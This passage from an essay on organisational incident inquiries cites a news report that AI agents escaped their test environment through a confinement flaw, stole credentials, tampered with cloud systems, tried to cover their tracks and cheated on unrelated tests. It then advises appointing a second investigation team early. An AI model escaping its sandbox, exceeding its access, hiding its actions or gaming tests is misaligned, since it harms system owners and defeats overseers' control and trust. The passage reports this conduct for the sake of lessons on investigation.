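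Danger can also continue outside the boundary. The Business Times' *OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face in 700-strong swarm, tried to cover tracks* describes two incidents on 19 July, after the period the outside inquiry covered. OpenAI disclosed both in its own report. In one, agents escaped their test environment through a flaw in the computer meant to confine them. In the other, they stole OpenAI credentials and tampered with its cloud systems. OpenAI also found that its agents had cheated on tests unrelated to hacking, including one involving a spreadsheet. Jeffrey Ladish, whose organisation Palisade Research studies AI agents, thought this made the behaviour more worrying, just as it is more worrying if a pupil cheats in every class than in only one. Someone who had read only about the Hugging Face attack might have looked for a fault in one cybersecurity test.

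The deeper inquiry may also never happen. Once the service is running again and the obvious fault is fixed, managers have less reason to pay for another investigation, particularly one that could examine their own decisions. The firm can reduce this risk by appointing the second team and setting its start date before the first team reports. It should also label the first report provisional and let the second team reject that report's conclusions as well as add to them.
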